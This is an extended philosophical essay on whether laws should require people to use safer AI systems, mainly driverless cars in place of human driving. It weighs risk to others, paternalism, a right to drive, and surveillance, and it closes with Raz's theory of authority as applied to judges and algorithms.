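Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard based their 2017 argument on the difference between necessary and unnecessary risk. People accept the danger they think motor travel requires but resent any danger beyond that, which is why laws against drunk driving are so popular. Once a driverless car can make the same trip with less risk to third parties, the extra risk from a human driver is no longer necessary, and the driver becomes, in their words, "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". A Level 4 car would be enough for their argument, even if it could handle only cities and sealed country roads.

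They expected lawsuits to create pressure for a ban. Someone hurt by a driver who had switched off a safer autonomous system could sue the driver for negligence or the manufacturer for offering manual control at all. They also considered an awkward precedent. The public has never demanded devices that stop cars from speeding, although these would save many lives. They replied that a speed limiter takes something away from drivers, whereas a driverless car frees them from a chore. That is true of many commuters, but people who love driving would lose something under a ban too.

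Sparrow and Howard also admitted that a minority of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. The drunk-robot comparison would not apply to anyone who endangers others less than the machine does, and risk to others would be no reason to make that person switch to a driverless car. They thought this stage would be short, because engineers who can build a car safer than the average driver should soon be able to build one safer than the best driver.

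Bhargava and Berkey give a fuller version of the argument:

1. If two ways of doing something are equally available, work about equally well and cost about the same, it is wrong to choose one that imposes a significantly higher risk of death and injury on others.
2. Driving imposes a significantly higher risk on others than riding in an autonomous vehicle.
3. The autonomous vehicle serves the purposes of travel at least as well.
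4. So once autonomous vehicles are as easy to get as ordinary cars and cost about the same, it is wrong to drive.

Their four conditions (availability, cost, effectiveness and lower risk to others) guarantee most of this. If the conditions hold, nearly all the disagreement is about the principle in the first step. They defend that principle with the case of drunk driving, which is wrong because it is more dangerous than driving sober, even when the alternative is waiting for hours or paying for a taxi. This suggests that people must accept at least modest expense or inconvenience to avoid endangering others. The principle requires less, since it applies only when the safer option costs about the same.

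They treat the lost pleasure of driving as one of these modest burdens. Drunk drivers would also lose a pleasure by staying sober, and nobody accepts that as an excuse for driving drunk. The other burdens depend on the person. Someone who already owns an ordinary car may keep driving it as long as replacing it would be expensive, but someone renting a car for a road trip must take the autonomous one if the price is the same. Today's drivers don't have to take the bus, because for most of them it is slower and less convenient.

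The principle also applies to choices that don't involve AI. Bhargava and Berkey think it would be wrong to drive a Hummer instead of a small car through an area with many pedestrians and hardly any other traffic, if both cars would do the job. They don't think the principle rules out large SUVs in general, since these protect their occupants in traffic full of other large vehicles.

A lot depends on the word "significantly". Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10 percent increase in the risk of death or serious injury as significant when it is imposed on large populations. This threshold is so low that a driverless car would meet it even if it were far less safe than Waymo's crash record suggests is possible, and even quite careful drivers would then be doing wrong by driving themselves.

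### The comparison with vaccination

Bhargava and Berkey use an analogy with compulsory vaccination to argue from a moral wrong to a legal ban. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, and if enough people are vaccinated, this also protects babies and sick people who can't be. For very contagious viruses, the vaccination rate must be above 90 to 95 percent. They argue that self-driving cars are similar because the cars can coordinate with one another, which makes them safer as more people use them.

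A 2018 European Commission report estimated that autonomous vehicles would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of vehicles, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. That is 110 lives for each of the first ten percentage points, about 210 for each point between 10 and 50 percent, and about 300 for each point after that. The gain per car nearly triples as adoption rises, but on these figures switching would still save lives when few others have switched. Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers while sharing the road with them, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on everyone switching. That makes each person's switch more valuable, but it weakens the argument that only a mandate can secure the benefit.

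A better parallel is with people who can't protect themselves and whose safety depends on what others choose. The option of buying a safer car doesn't help a pedestrian or a child on a bicycle, just as the option of a vaccine doesn't help a newborn.

Bhargava and Berkey accept that vaccine mandates are controversial but think a ban on new ordinary cars would be easier to defend. A vaccine enters a person's body and carries a small risk that the person would not otherwise run. They argue that riding in a safer car does neither and only reduces the risks of driving. They are mostly right about the body, but their claim about risk is weaker, because a software fault that hits thousands of cars at once is a new kind of danger even if the total risk is lower. A ban also burdens people for longer, since a vaccination takes a few minutes and a ban on driving applies every day.

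### Ratoff's pleasure drive

In 2022, the philosopher William Ratoff replied to Dorf and to Sparrow and Howard. He interprets "harm to others" in Mill's principle as a violation of someone's rights. If it meant any loss of wellbeing, he argues, the state could forbid a divorce because it would make the other spouse miserable. On his interpretation, the state may ban human driving only if it violates someone's rights.

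Ratoff agrees that people have a right not to be exposed to unnecessary risk, but he concludes that it covers only risks above some threshold. He accepts the right because it explains what is wrong with speeding through a neighbourhood full of families. Someone who jogs on the pavement instead of using a treadmill at home also creates an unnecessary risk, since a stranger is slightly more likely to be knocked over, but hardly anyone thinks the jogger has wronged the stranger.

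He then compares driving to work with going for a drive for fun. Suppose a drive imposes a risk X on others, and the same trip in a self-driving car imposes a smaller risk Y. Someone who drives for fun could have stayed at home and watched television, which endangers nobody, so all of X is unnecessary. Someone who drives to work could have used the self-driving car, so only X − Y is unnecessary, which is less than X because Y is more than zero. If the unnecessary risk of a pleasure drive is below the threshold, so is that of driving to work. And since a pleasure drive seems to violate nobody's rights, the state may not ban people from driving themselves.

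Ratoff leaves open whether people morally ought to use the safer car. He also denies that a large enough benefit could by itself justify a ban. He says a government may not confiscate 99.9 percent of Jeff Bezos's property just because the world would be better overall.

In 2014, the US had 32,675 road deaths over 3,026 billion miles of driving, or one death per 93 million miles. Ratoff cites these figures to show how little danger a single drive involves, but gives the rate as one death per 1.08 million miles, probably by misreading 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles. Correcting the mistake helps Ratoff's argument, because it makes the risk about 86 times smaller. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which Skeptic reports, a ten-mile drive has about one chance in 8.4 million of ending in a death, including the driver's own.

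### Ratios and added risk

Bhargava and Berkey compare ordinary sober driving with drunk driving, while Ratoff compares it with a pleasure drive. These comparisons suggest different ways of measuring risk. Hypothetical risks of 1 for ordinary sober driving, 0.2 for the AI and 4 for drunk driving can help show how much this matters.

The figure for AI is consistent with Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes and the 81 percent that NetChoice, a technology trade group, cites from the insurance institute's study. Both percentages include crashes that other drivers caused, so they are only a rough guide to the danger the cars pose to others.

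A factor of four is reasonable for the crash risk of a mildly drunk driver. NHTSA estimates that drivers at the legal limit of 0.08 percent blood alcohol are about four times as likely to crash as sober drivers, and that those at 0.15 percent are at least twelve times as likely. For deaths, a factor of four is probably much too low. Even if drunk drivers drove one in every fifty miles, their 30 percent share of US road deaths would mean about 21 times as many deaths per drunk mile as per sober mile, and official estimates suggest that people drive drunk much less often than that.

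| Choice | Risks compared | Ratio | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving instead of using an AI that is twice as safe | 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Driving instead of using an AI at the assumed level | 1 and 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Driving instead of using an AI that is 1,000 times as safe | 1 and 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Driving at the legal alcohol limit instead of sober | 4 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Driving at nearly twice the limit instead of sober | 12 and 1 | 12 | 11 |
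| Going for a pleasure drive instead of staying at home | 1 and 0 | Infinite | 1 |

The comparison with drunk driving holds up well in relative terms. Using the AI would avoid four-fifths of the danger from ordinary driving, and being sober would avoid three-quarters of the danger from driving at the legal alcohol limit. But someone who drives instead of using the AI adds only about a quarter as much danger as someone who drives at the limit instead of sober. The fraction is much smaller if the comparison is with very drunk drivers or counts only deaths.

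However safe the AI becomes, the risk that someone adds by driving instead of using it can never exceed 1, the whole risk of driving. Dorf asked whether a ban would be justified if self-driving cars were ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer. Going from ten times to a thousand times safer raises the added risk only from 0.9 to 0.999. If the added risk is too small to justify a ban when the AI is ten times safer, further improvements in the AI will hardly change that.

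Neither the risk ratio nor the added risk is enough alone. A ratio can show that a risk is mostly avoidable, but a test based only on ratios would rule out jogging, because a jogger imposes infinitely more risk on others than someone on a treadmill. Added risk is closer to what matters to potential victims, but imposing even a small added risk can be wrong without a good reason. At four times the ordinary risk, a ten-mile drunk drive would have about one chance in two million of killing anyone, and nobody thinks that excuses it.

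Bhargava and Berkey anticipate part of this problem. They say their analogy doesn't require the two reductions in risk to be the same size, because people would usually give up less convenience by riding in an autonomous vehicle than by staying sober or waiting for a lift home. That is a good reply if people lose almost nothing by giving up driving. Preventing 0.8 units of risk with no inconvenience could be better than preventing 3 units with great inconvenience. The reply is much weaker for someone to whom driving matters a lot.

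The comparison also changes when risk is added up over a year. Someone who drives ten miles home at the legal limit once a month adds 360 units of risk (120 miles times 3). Someone who drives 12,000 miles sober instead of using the AI adds 9,600, or about 27 times as much. But giving up all that driving is a far greater sacrifice than giving up twelve drunk trips, so it would be unfair to conclude from the totals that the sober driver behaves worse. Risk per mile is the better measure for judging a ban, since the burden of a ban also grows with the miles. Still, a legislature might care more about ordinary driving than its risk per trip suggests, because the yearly total is so much larger.

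### What other people get in return

Ratoff's argument depends on the claim that a pleasure drive wrongs nobody. Bhargava and Berkey reject this. They think driving on public roads just for fun is often wrong already, and that people don't take the danger to others seriously enough. This answers Ratoff, but few people will want to condemn every pleasure drive, so an advocate of a ban who needs voters to agree would do better with another reply.

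One such reply uses Ratoff's definition of unnecessary risk, which is a risk that some other activity would avoid while providing the same benefits. Television doesn't give someone who loves driving the same benefits as a drive, so at least some of the risk of a pleasure drive isn't unnecessary in Ratoff's sense. A bored commuter gets nothing from driving that a self-driving car wouldn't provide, so his added risk of 0.8 is unnecessary, even though it is smaller than the pleasure drive's 1. This undermines the step from pleasure drives to commuting. But the reply doesn't work for a commuter who enjoys driving, and a ban would apply to both the bored commuter and the one who enjoys it.

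Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, had already rejected the idea that people tolerate traffic because its risks fall below a threshold. They adapt a thought experiment about a hand grenade from the philosopher Jason Brennan's libertarian case for compulsory vaccination, and use it to argue that the risk is not negligible and that people don't accept such risks without some form of compensation. A similar case brings out the same intuition. Suppose a neighbour's hobby involved a live grenade and was as likely to kill a passer-by as his driving is. Most people would want the hobby stopped, although they put up with the driving.

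Part of that reaction may come from the grenade, which is frightening because it is made to kill. But compensation plausibly explains why people accept the danger of traffic. Even people who never drive benefit from deliveries, ambulances and lifts from friends in exchange for living with that danger. If self-driving cars offered all of this with less danger, anyone who chose to drive would expose others to extra risk and give them nothing in return. Keen drivers could perhaps accept the risk from one another as a fair trade for being able to drive, but pedestrians would bear the risk without getting that benefit.

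Risk to others is a better basis for a ban than the drunk-driving analogy, because it explains both why human driving is acceptable now and why it might become unacceptable. It also shows how much an advocate of a ban would have to prove first. For example, in a town where self-driving cars can't handle the winter roads, people still depend on human drivers, so the benefits of human driving are still a fair return for its risks.

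### Small risks that add up

Even if Ratoff is right that no single drive wrongs anyone, the deaths add up. If deaths fell in line with the assumed figure of 0.2, replacing every human driver would have prevented about 31,000 of the 39,254 US road deaths in 2024. Nobody has yet shown that deaths would fall that much, but even half that reduction would have saved more than 15,000 people. The question is whether the state may restrict acts because together they kill thousands, even if each is too harmless to violate a right.

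Existing traffic law suggests that an added risk of 0.8 may be enough to violate others' rights. A rule of thumb in road-safety research is that fatal crashes rise with about the third or fourth power of average traffic speed. Applied roughly to one driver, the rule implies that going at 35 mph instead of 30 adds between 0.6 and 0.85 to the risk of a fatal crash. That is about as much as driving instead of using the AI adds, and police fine people for it. If 0.8 is below the threshold for violating rights, many ordinary speeding fines are unjust on Ratoff's principle. Ratoff defends speed limits with the example of someone driving at 150 mph, which is far easier to condemn than most of the speeding the law deals with.

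Indicator lights are an even harder case for Ratoff. If a driver who gives careful hand signals in daylight is 10 percent more dangerous than one who uses lights, the added risk is 0.1, an eighth of the risk added by refusing the AI. Yet Ratoff thinks the state may require lights, because there would be many more serious accidents if people signalled with lights, hands or small flags whenever they felt like it. This defence relies on what happens when many people do something, and his argument is supposed to exclude that kind of reasoning.

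He could give up these laws, but very few people would agree with him. He could also argue that speed limits and lights are shared rules that make drivers predictable to one another, and that breaking them is wrong once everyone relies on them. This argument has some force, since a hand signal that nobody recognises is dangerous in a way that competent driving is not. But a legislature could then presumably create new shared rules, such as one reserving some roads for cars that coordinate electronically.

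It seems better to accept that small risks can justify regulation when they add up. This can be consistent with Mill's principle, which allows coercion "to prevent harm to others", because a law can prevent a great deal of harm even if nobody can say which of the forbidden acts would have caused it. Environmental law often works this way, since one car's exhaust makes almost no difference to anyone's lungs. Müller and Gogoll point out that pollution has a much more complicated causal chain than a crash, where a single driver is usually responsible. If anything, that makes it easier to justify regulating dangerous driving than exhaust.

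The most relevant recent work, by Turner, looks at whole practices in this way. Turner argues that it is wrong to continue a harmful practice when a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and serves the same functions. Both the harm and the reduction in harm must be significant, but Turner applies this threshold to the practice instead of the act. Manual driving easily meets it, with about 1.35 million road deaths a year worldwide. Turner cites Ratoff for this figure but doesn't address Ratoff's argument about rights, and no direct reply to either Ratoff or Bhargava and Berkey appears to have been published.

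Turner's principle is about what is morally wrong, so it doesn't automatically justify a ban. But Turner thinks it can support a mandate when people are slow to adopt the better alternative, and gives two historical examples. Only about 14 percent of Americans in cars wore seat belts in 1984, before state laws required them. Paint makers had good substitutes for lead by the 1950s, but Americans kept using lead paint in homes until the federal government banned it in 1978. The paint example is more useful here because lead poisoned children who had no say in the matter. Seat belts mainly protect the wearer, so someone who accepts Mill's principle could support the paint ban and reject the seat-belt laws.

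Adding up small risks cannot settle the matter alone, or it would justify banning jogging and setting very low speed limits everywhere. The freedoms a law takes away also add up, and one way to weigh them against the risks is to use the value US transport regulators put on preventing a death, a little over $13 million. On the assumed figures, the added deaths from driving instead of using the AI would then cost roughly 13 cents a mile, or $1.30 for a ten-mile drive. Counting injuries would raise this figure, and leaving out the driver's own death would lower it. Many commuters would probably not pay that much to steer, but someone who loves driving might gladly do so. This suggests that the harm to others could justify a charge on driving more easily than a ban, although a charge does nothing for someone a driver kills.

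### Keeping some driving

A ban need not end manual driving altogether. Müller and Gogoll would exclude manually driven cars only from regular traffic, and they try to reconcile the moral case for a ban with many people's fondness for driving. The obvious compromise is to allow manual driving on private roads and racetracks, where everyone present has agreed to the risk. Bhargava and Berkey accept this, but they don't want manufacturers to offer a manual mode for fun on public roads. They worry that if one company sold it, its competitors would feel pressure to do the same.

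People who enjoy driving through the countryside or to work would find a racetrack a poor substitute. A car could instead let its driver steer and accelerate while software prevented most dangerous manoeuvres, much as stability control already corrects a skid. Suppose this reduced the risk from 1 to 0.4, and that letting the AI drive alone reduced it to 0.2. Requiring cars with this software would achieve three-quarters of the safety gain, and drivers would keep much of what they value. Advocates of a complete ban would then have to justify it by the further reduction from 0.4 to 0.2.

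## Personal autonomy and risks people take for themselves

A ban on human driving would protect drivers themselves as well as pedestrians and other motorists. Under Mill's harm principle, the benefit to the drivers does not count in favor of a ban. The extra danger of driving instead of using the AI came to about 13 cents a mile when every death was counted. If half of those deaths were the drivers' own, harm to others would account for only 6 or 7 cents. To count the rest, an advocate of a ban would have to defend paternalism.

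### When the state may protect people from themselves

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the main positions with Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, even in order to die, the soft paternalist has to let him. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to stop him even then. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), the best-known defence of the soft view, argues that the state may interfere with a dangerous choice only if it isn't voluntary enough.

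Dworkin distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist would use force only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own goals. On this view, if someone prefers safety to convenience, the state may make her wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist would correct people's goals too, and could make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he cares more about the wind in his hair than about safety.

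Many drivers do seem to overestimate their own skill. In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked American students to compare their driving with that of the others in their group, and 93 percent put themselves in the more skilful half. A driver who keeps the wheel because she wrongly thinks she is safer than the machine has chosen a bad way to keep herself safe. A soft paternalist could require the car to show her the difference in risk before she switched the automation off. If she understood it and still preferred to drive, a soft paternalist would have to let her, and so would a weak paternalist, because she would have made no mistake.

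### Conly's case for coercion

The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), defends much more coercion than Feinberg would allow. If the person next to her were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and wouldn't listen, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary choices are similar. People want to be healthy and solvent, but they smoke and borrow too much because of flaws in reasoning that education doesn't cure. Conly would ban cigarettes and trans fats and make restaurants serve smaller portions.

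Conly would leave people's goals alone and correct only how they pursue them, which a review of the book, *Against autonomy* (2014), calls "means-only paternalism". She also doubts that anyone can draw Feinberg's line. A motorcyclist may know the accident statistics but never have pictured life with a brain injury, so it is unclear whether he counts as informed. She concludes that the only test is whether a law's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people it coerces.

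Her point about the motorcyclist is a good one, since most drivers also only half know their risk. But her cost-benefit test supports a driving ban much less than it supports a smoking ban. At the 2024 US death rate, there would be about one death, counting drivers and everyone else, for every 140 people who drive 12,000 miles a year for fifty years. An AI that prevented four-fifths of these deaths would save about one life for every 175 drivers. Smoking kills up to half of long-term smokers. A purely paternalistic driving ban would also do little for bored commuters, many of whom would switch without being forced. It would mainly affect people who are overconfident or slow to change, and people who love driving and have the most to lose.

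In his review of Conly's *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin raises a different problem about punishment. A court can tell a reckless driver that he put his fellow citizens at risk of death, but it can tell a rider without a helmet only that he put himself at risk, which Dworkin thinks is a poor reason to condemn him and hurt him further. Conly agrees that the state should often act against the makers of a harmful product instead of its users. Dworkin replies that the state would then be jailing a manufacturer for selling people something they wanted.

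His objection does not rule out taxes, permits and technical fixes such as the seat-belt interlock. But Americans rejected the interlock and later accepted fines for not wearing a belt, so paternalism without punishment is not necessarily easier to accept.

Dworkin also thinks that data about outcomes cannot settle the disagreement, because the disagreement is partly about what kind of person a society should respect. People who believe in democracy want poorly informed citizens to keep the vote, and opponents of paternalism likewise want people who are bad at looking after themselves to keep making most of their own decisions.

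### A patient who refuses the better plan

Medicine is a stricter test of paternalism, because the patient bears nearly all the risk. Suppose an AI predicts the results of cancer treatment better than any doctor. It recommends a plan that gives a 34-year-old woman a 90 percent chance of surviving five years but will probably leave her infertile. She chooses a milder treatment that the hospital also offers, which gives her an 84 percent chance.

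A soft paternalist would check that the patient understands the figures and that nobody has pressured her, and would then accept her decision. Conly would also have little reason to object, because the patient wants to live and to have a child, and she accepts a six-percentage-point lower chance of survival for a better chance of achieving both. The AI's plan is better only if survival is all that matters. Overruling her would require strong paternalism, because the state would be replacing her goals with its own.

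The case is harder when a man refuses the treatment because he is sure that herbs will cure him. Like the antifreeze drinker, he is mistaken about means, but doctors may not treat him against his will if he is legally competent. Dworkin points out that societies give competent patients an absolute right to refuse treatment knowing that some will harm their own health by using it, and that it is unclear how anyone who judges laws only by their consequences could justify this right.

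Conly could answer that forcing treatment on people has terrible side effects. Staff would have to restrain a struggling patient for months of chemotherapy, and frightened people would stay away from hospitals. That answer protects most refusals but not all. If one painless injection would save the man's life, and forcing it on him would scare nobody else, her test would seem to favour force, though medical law would still forbid it. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) describes Mill's rule as "almost axiomatic" in bioethics.

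A legislature could respect a patient's refusal of treatment and still restrict driving, because a driver endangers strangers. When an illness threatens others, the law treats patients more like drivers. Many places, for example, can confine someone with infectious tuberculosis who refuses treatment. Forced treatment, like compulsory vaccination, also invades the body, which a driving restriction does not. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but patients reasonably disagree about how much pain or infertility an extra chance of survival is worth.

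In English law, patients can refuse a treatment but can't demand one that their doctor considers clinically wrong. The Court of Appeal stated this rule in 2005 when it overturned a High Court judgment in favour of Leslie Burke, who had a degenerative brain disease. Burke had asked the High Court in 2004 to rule that doctors could not withdraw artificial feeding before his death was imminent. Under this rule, a patient could turn down an AI's plan but probably could not make a hospital offer one that a doctor had drawn up unaided. If every hospital used the AI, the patient might have to choose between its plan and no treatment, even though no law forced the plan on them.

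### Control of the car and control of the journey

For drivers, autonomy can mean control over the car or control over the direction of their lives, and these can conflict. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, separate the two using a scheme from the traffic psychologist John Michon. At the operational level, a driver steers and presses the pedals. At the tactical level, she decides when to overtake, turn or slow down. At the strategic level, she decides where to go, by what route, and whether the trip is worth its cost and risk. Santoni de Sio and Fossa treat the first two levels as control over driving and connect the third with the freedom to pursue a good life.

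One objection to losing control over driving is that the way people drive can express moral attitudes, such as care for cyclists. If a programmer decides how much room a car leaves when it passes a bicycle, a considerate driver can no longer decide that herself. This objection seems weak if the car leaves more room than most drivers do, because the cyclist needs the space and has little reason to care who was considerate enough to leave it.

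Santoni de Sio and Fossa think that respect for autonomy supports both partial and full automation of driving. Cars that share the task with a person preserve people's control over driving. But someone who can't see well enough to drive can't supervise a machine either, so protecting people's freedom to go where they want favours cars that need no driver. They think the standard engineering levels of automation offer no good way to reconcile the two.

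If Phoenix banned human driving, a keen driver would lose control of the car but could still choose her destination. A blind woman, who can't drive anyway, could take a driverless car to work without asking anyone for a lift, and a man of 85 who had given up his licence could visit his friends again. Douma, Lari and Andersen (2017) argue in *The Legal Obligations, Obstacles, and Opportunities for Automated and Connected Vehicles* that American transport still fails many people who can't drive, despite decades of disability law, and that self-driving vehicles are a chance to fix this.

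However, the blind woman could benefit from driverless cars without a ban on human driving. She needs the law to permit the cars, and perhaps to subsidise them. A ban would help her only indirectly, by making the streets safer to cross or by bringing companies enough customers to lower fares and serve more places. Rules that require human control harm her more obviously. Where a state requires a licensed driver inside every automated vehicle, as New York does, she can't travel alone in one.

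Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that disabled people are unlikely to gain much from self-driving cars if manufacturers design them for wealthy, able-bodied drivers. Permission to use the cars may therefore not be enough to benefit disabled people. Partly for this reason, Santoni de Sio and Fossa treat having a say in transport policy as a further kind of autonomy.

The two kinds of control overlap for people who value driving itself. If someone drives mountain roads on Sundays for pleasure, a ban on human driving would take away one of her goals as well as her control of the car.

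### Whether there is a right to drive

The philosopher Joseph Kranak's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* (2020) considers a future in which autonomous vehicles are much safer and every vehicle owner can afford one. Kranak first tries to derive a right to drive from less controversial rights, such as freedom of movement, and concludes that this fails. This may be because a passenger in a good driverless car can go wherever a driver can.

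Kranak then looks at the consequences and does find a right to drive, since the paternalistic reasons for denying it are too weak. But he thinks the risk to people outside the car and the damage to property justify limiting that right to private roads. If he is right, the case for banning human driving on public roads depends on harm to others, and drivers' own safety adds little to it. Ratoff would deny that even harm to others justifies a ban.

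Kranak's argument does not show that freedom of movement is irrelevant. A driverless car replaces a car with a steering wheel only if it takes people where they want to go. If a company or an official can override their choice of destination, freedom of movement is a reason to keep the steering wheel.

Even without a general right to drive, people may lose something valuable when they stop. The political philosopher Matthew Crawford, who is also a motorcycle mechanic, sees manual competence as a kind of ethical practice. According to M. R. O'Connor's New Yorker article *The Fight for the Right to Drive* (2019), he argues that being able to fix things gives people meaningful work and more power to act for themselves, and helps them understand the built world. In *Why We Drive* (2020), Crawford applied similar ideas to driving. A driver who feels her tyres slip on a wet bend has to judge what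 to do, and she finds out at once whether she judged well. Passengers don't get this experience, and few other everyday activities provide it.

In a passage that Dworkin quotes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mill praises the person who "employs all his faculties" in choosing a plan of life. A person can do that well without ever driving, so the passage does not support Crawford's view, though it might seem to.

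Crawford gives lawmakers a good reason to allow skilled driving, but a weak reason to allow it among people who haven't accepted the risk. Surgery is also a demanding skill, and nobody would let a surgeon operate for his own fulfilment if a machine did it better. Much ordinary driving is waiting in traffic, and people can find the same satisfaction in carpentry or sailing. But people whose particular skill needs open roads would still lose something.

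### The German Commission and its chairman

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gave the driver's choice more protection than Kranak does. Its 2017 rule questions compulsory use only "if it entails submission to technological imperatives", a danger it describes as "degrading the subject to a mere network element". The Commission wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" and thought that elected lawmakers should weigh safety against basic rights.

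The rule echoes Kant's idea that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. It is also conditional. A law that required people to ride in driverless cars, but let them choose where and when to go without being monitored, would do much less to reduce them to network elements than a system that routed every car from a central computer.

The Commission also argued that autonomous people may make objectively unreasonable decisions, and that the state should not close off large areas of life supposedly for citizens' own good. Its examples of such decisions, driving more aggressively and exceeding the advisory speed limit, are poor ones because an aggressive driver also endangers other people.

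The Commission's chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2011. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* quotes an interview he gave to Volkswagen. He said the state must promote technology that significantly lowers accident rates, but must not put citizens in a position where they have to entrust themselves to it. They should be able to decide "whether to surrender the steering wheel or not". Asked whether insurers might price human drivers off the road, he thought it possible, and said society would have to decide whether to accept that or defend driving oneself as a basic right.

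This is the opinion of a former judge, and no German court appears to have ruled on a driving ban. The Constitutional Court does read the constitution as protecting almost anything a person chooses to do, and in 1989 it said this included riding a horse in the woods. But it upheld the limits on riding, because the constitution allows proportionate restrictions. A driving ban would probably face the same test. Its opponents could argue that a milder law, such as one requiring software that prevents most dangerous manoeuvres, would save nearly as many lives.

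### Power over movement

Some opponents of compulsory automation worry less about giving up driving than about who would control the car instead. The conservative writer Charles Cooke wants a constitutional amendment to protect the right to drive. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, he fears that Americans would otherwise end up in a "Panopticon", a prison where a guard can watch every cell.

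A company or government that controlled the cars could record where people go, stop them remotely or refuse to carry them. It might even refuse for good reasons. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines a car that won't let its owner drive to a party because the weather is hazardous. In June 2025, Waymo suspended its service in downtown Los Angeles after people burned several of its cars during protests. That was a reasonable decision, and anyone with an ordinary car could still drive. Under a mandate, people could not have used even their own cars if the maker had made the same decision.

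People who drive themselves are already easy to track. Police cameras read number plates, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' precise locations without proper consent. A person can still avoid much of this tracking by driving an old car and leaving her phone at home, but she would lose that option if self-driving cars were mandatory.

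The German Commission took the danger seriously enough to say that if central traffic control meant people could no longer travel unobserved, gains in safety and convenience could not justify it. It discussed several safeguards:

- Cars could navigate with their own sensors and stored information, so that no central computer had to guide them.
- Factory settings could block the collection of any data that safety doesn't require, until the driver turned it on.
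- Cars that exchange information with one another could do so under pseudonyms.
- Independent testing institutes and consumer groups could monitor the whole process.

The Commission also wanted users to decide who gets their data, but it recognised that their choice is voluntary only if they have serious alternatives. A mandate takes away the main alternative, and someone who can reach her job only in an automated car can't really refuse its terms of service. The limits on tracking would therefore have to be in the law itself. One model is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been.

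Remote stopping is harder to restrict because a company that discovers a dangerous fault should be able to take its cars off the road. The law could still require a public record of each remote stop and, except in an emergency, a court order before anyone stops a particular person's car. To limit refusals of service, legislators could borrow from the law of common carriers, which requires railways and similar businesses to serve everyone who pays unless they have a good reason not to. Passengers would also need a quick appeal to a person, since winning a court case months later doesn't help someone who missed a hospital appointment.

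These rules could prevent most everyday abuse by companies, but they would do much less against a government willing to break or repeal them. A government needs roadblocks and many police officers, some of whom may refuse, to stop ten thousand human drivers on their way to a demonstration. It might need only one command to stop the same number of connected cars. A later parliament could also drop the safeguards and keep the mandate, and by then many cars might have no steering wheel.

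The strongest protection is therefore in the car's design. A car that can finish a journey without contacting anyone is hard to use against its passengers, and so is one with a slow manual mode for emergencies. Both features reduce safety, since a company can't easily stop an offline car with faulty software, and some people would misuse the manual mode. In a country with independent courts and good alternatives to the car, that loss of safety is probably worth accepting, and the danger of political control is more a reason to write a mandate carefully than to reject it. Where courts can't restrain the police, that danger may be reason enough to reject a mandate, however safe the cars are.

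## Decisions made over other people: doctors, judges, officials and soldiers

Doctors and judges hold their power for other people's sake, so if an AI decides better than they do, any serious objection has to come from the people it decides about. Defendants, patients, benefit claimants and civilians in a war zone might prefer a human decision, even from someone who makes more mistakes than the AI, but it is less clear that they are entitled to one.

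### When an order binds

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is that authorities exist to serve the people under them. An order binds someone if it meets two conditions:

- **Normal justification:** she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the order than by using her own judgement.
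- **Independence:** on this subject, complying with those reasons matters more than deciding for herself.

A junior doctor is obliged to follow her hospital's dose limits because she will harm fewer patients that way than by working out every dose herself. She must follow them even when she disagrees, because most of the benefit would be lost if she obeyed only when she agreed. But she is entitled to make some choices for herself, such as whom to marry. Software would have no authority to pick her husband even if it predicted happy marriages better than anyone could.

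Both of Raz's conditions seem to favour an AI that outperforms officials. A judge already has reasons to release people who will come back to court and to detain those who will hurt someone. If she does this better by following an algorithm, the algorithm meets the normal justification condition. The independence condition doesn't protect her discretion, because her wish to decide counts for very little when someone else goes to jail. Raz's account therefore supports requiring a judge to follow the algorithm more readily than it supports requiring someone who loves driving to let an AI drive.

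However, a judge's reasons go beyond predicting correctly, because she also has to hear both sides, treat similar defendants alike and explain her ruling. An algorithm that improved her predictions but left her unable to explain them could fail Raz's test despite its accuracy. Raz's conditions also concern people who follow orders, but guards can take a defendant to a cell whether or not he obeys. Even if the judge ought to obey the AI, we need a further argument to show that the state may imprison the defendant based on the AI's output.

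Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, thinks this requirement causes trouble for Raz's whole account. An AI whose workings nobody understands could still meet it, because people can learn from the system's record that it is reliable, as they do with surgeons. This works for diagnosing kidney disease, where later tests often show who was right, but it works badly for sentencing, where no later event shows that five years was correct.

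*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that normal justification misses what makes a democratic government legitimate. If that is right, good decisions are not enough, and it also matters whether the people under an authority had a say in it. An elected legislature could give them some of that say by voting for the mandate, but a defendant still would not learn from the vote why the system sent him to jail.

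### Doubts about a right to a human decision

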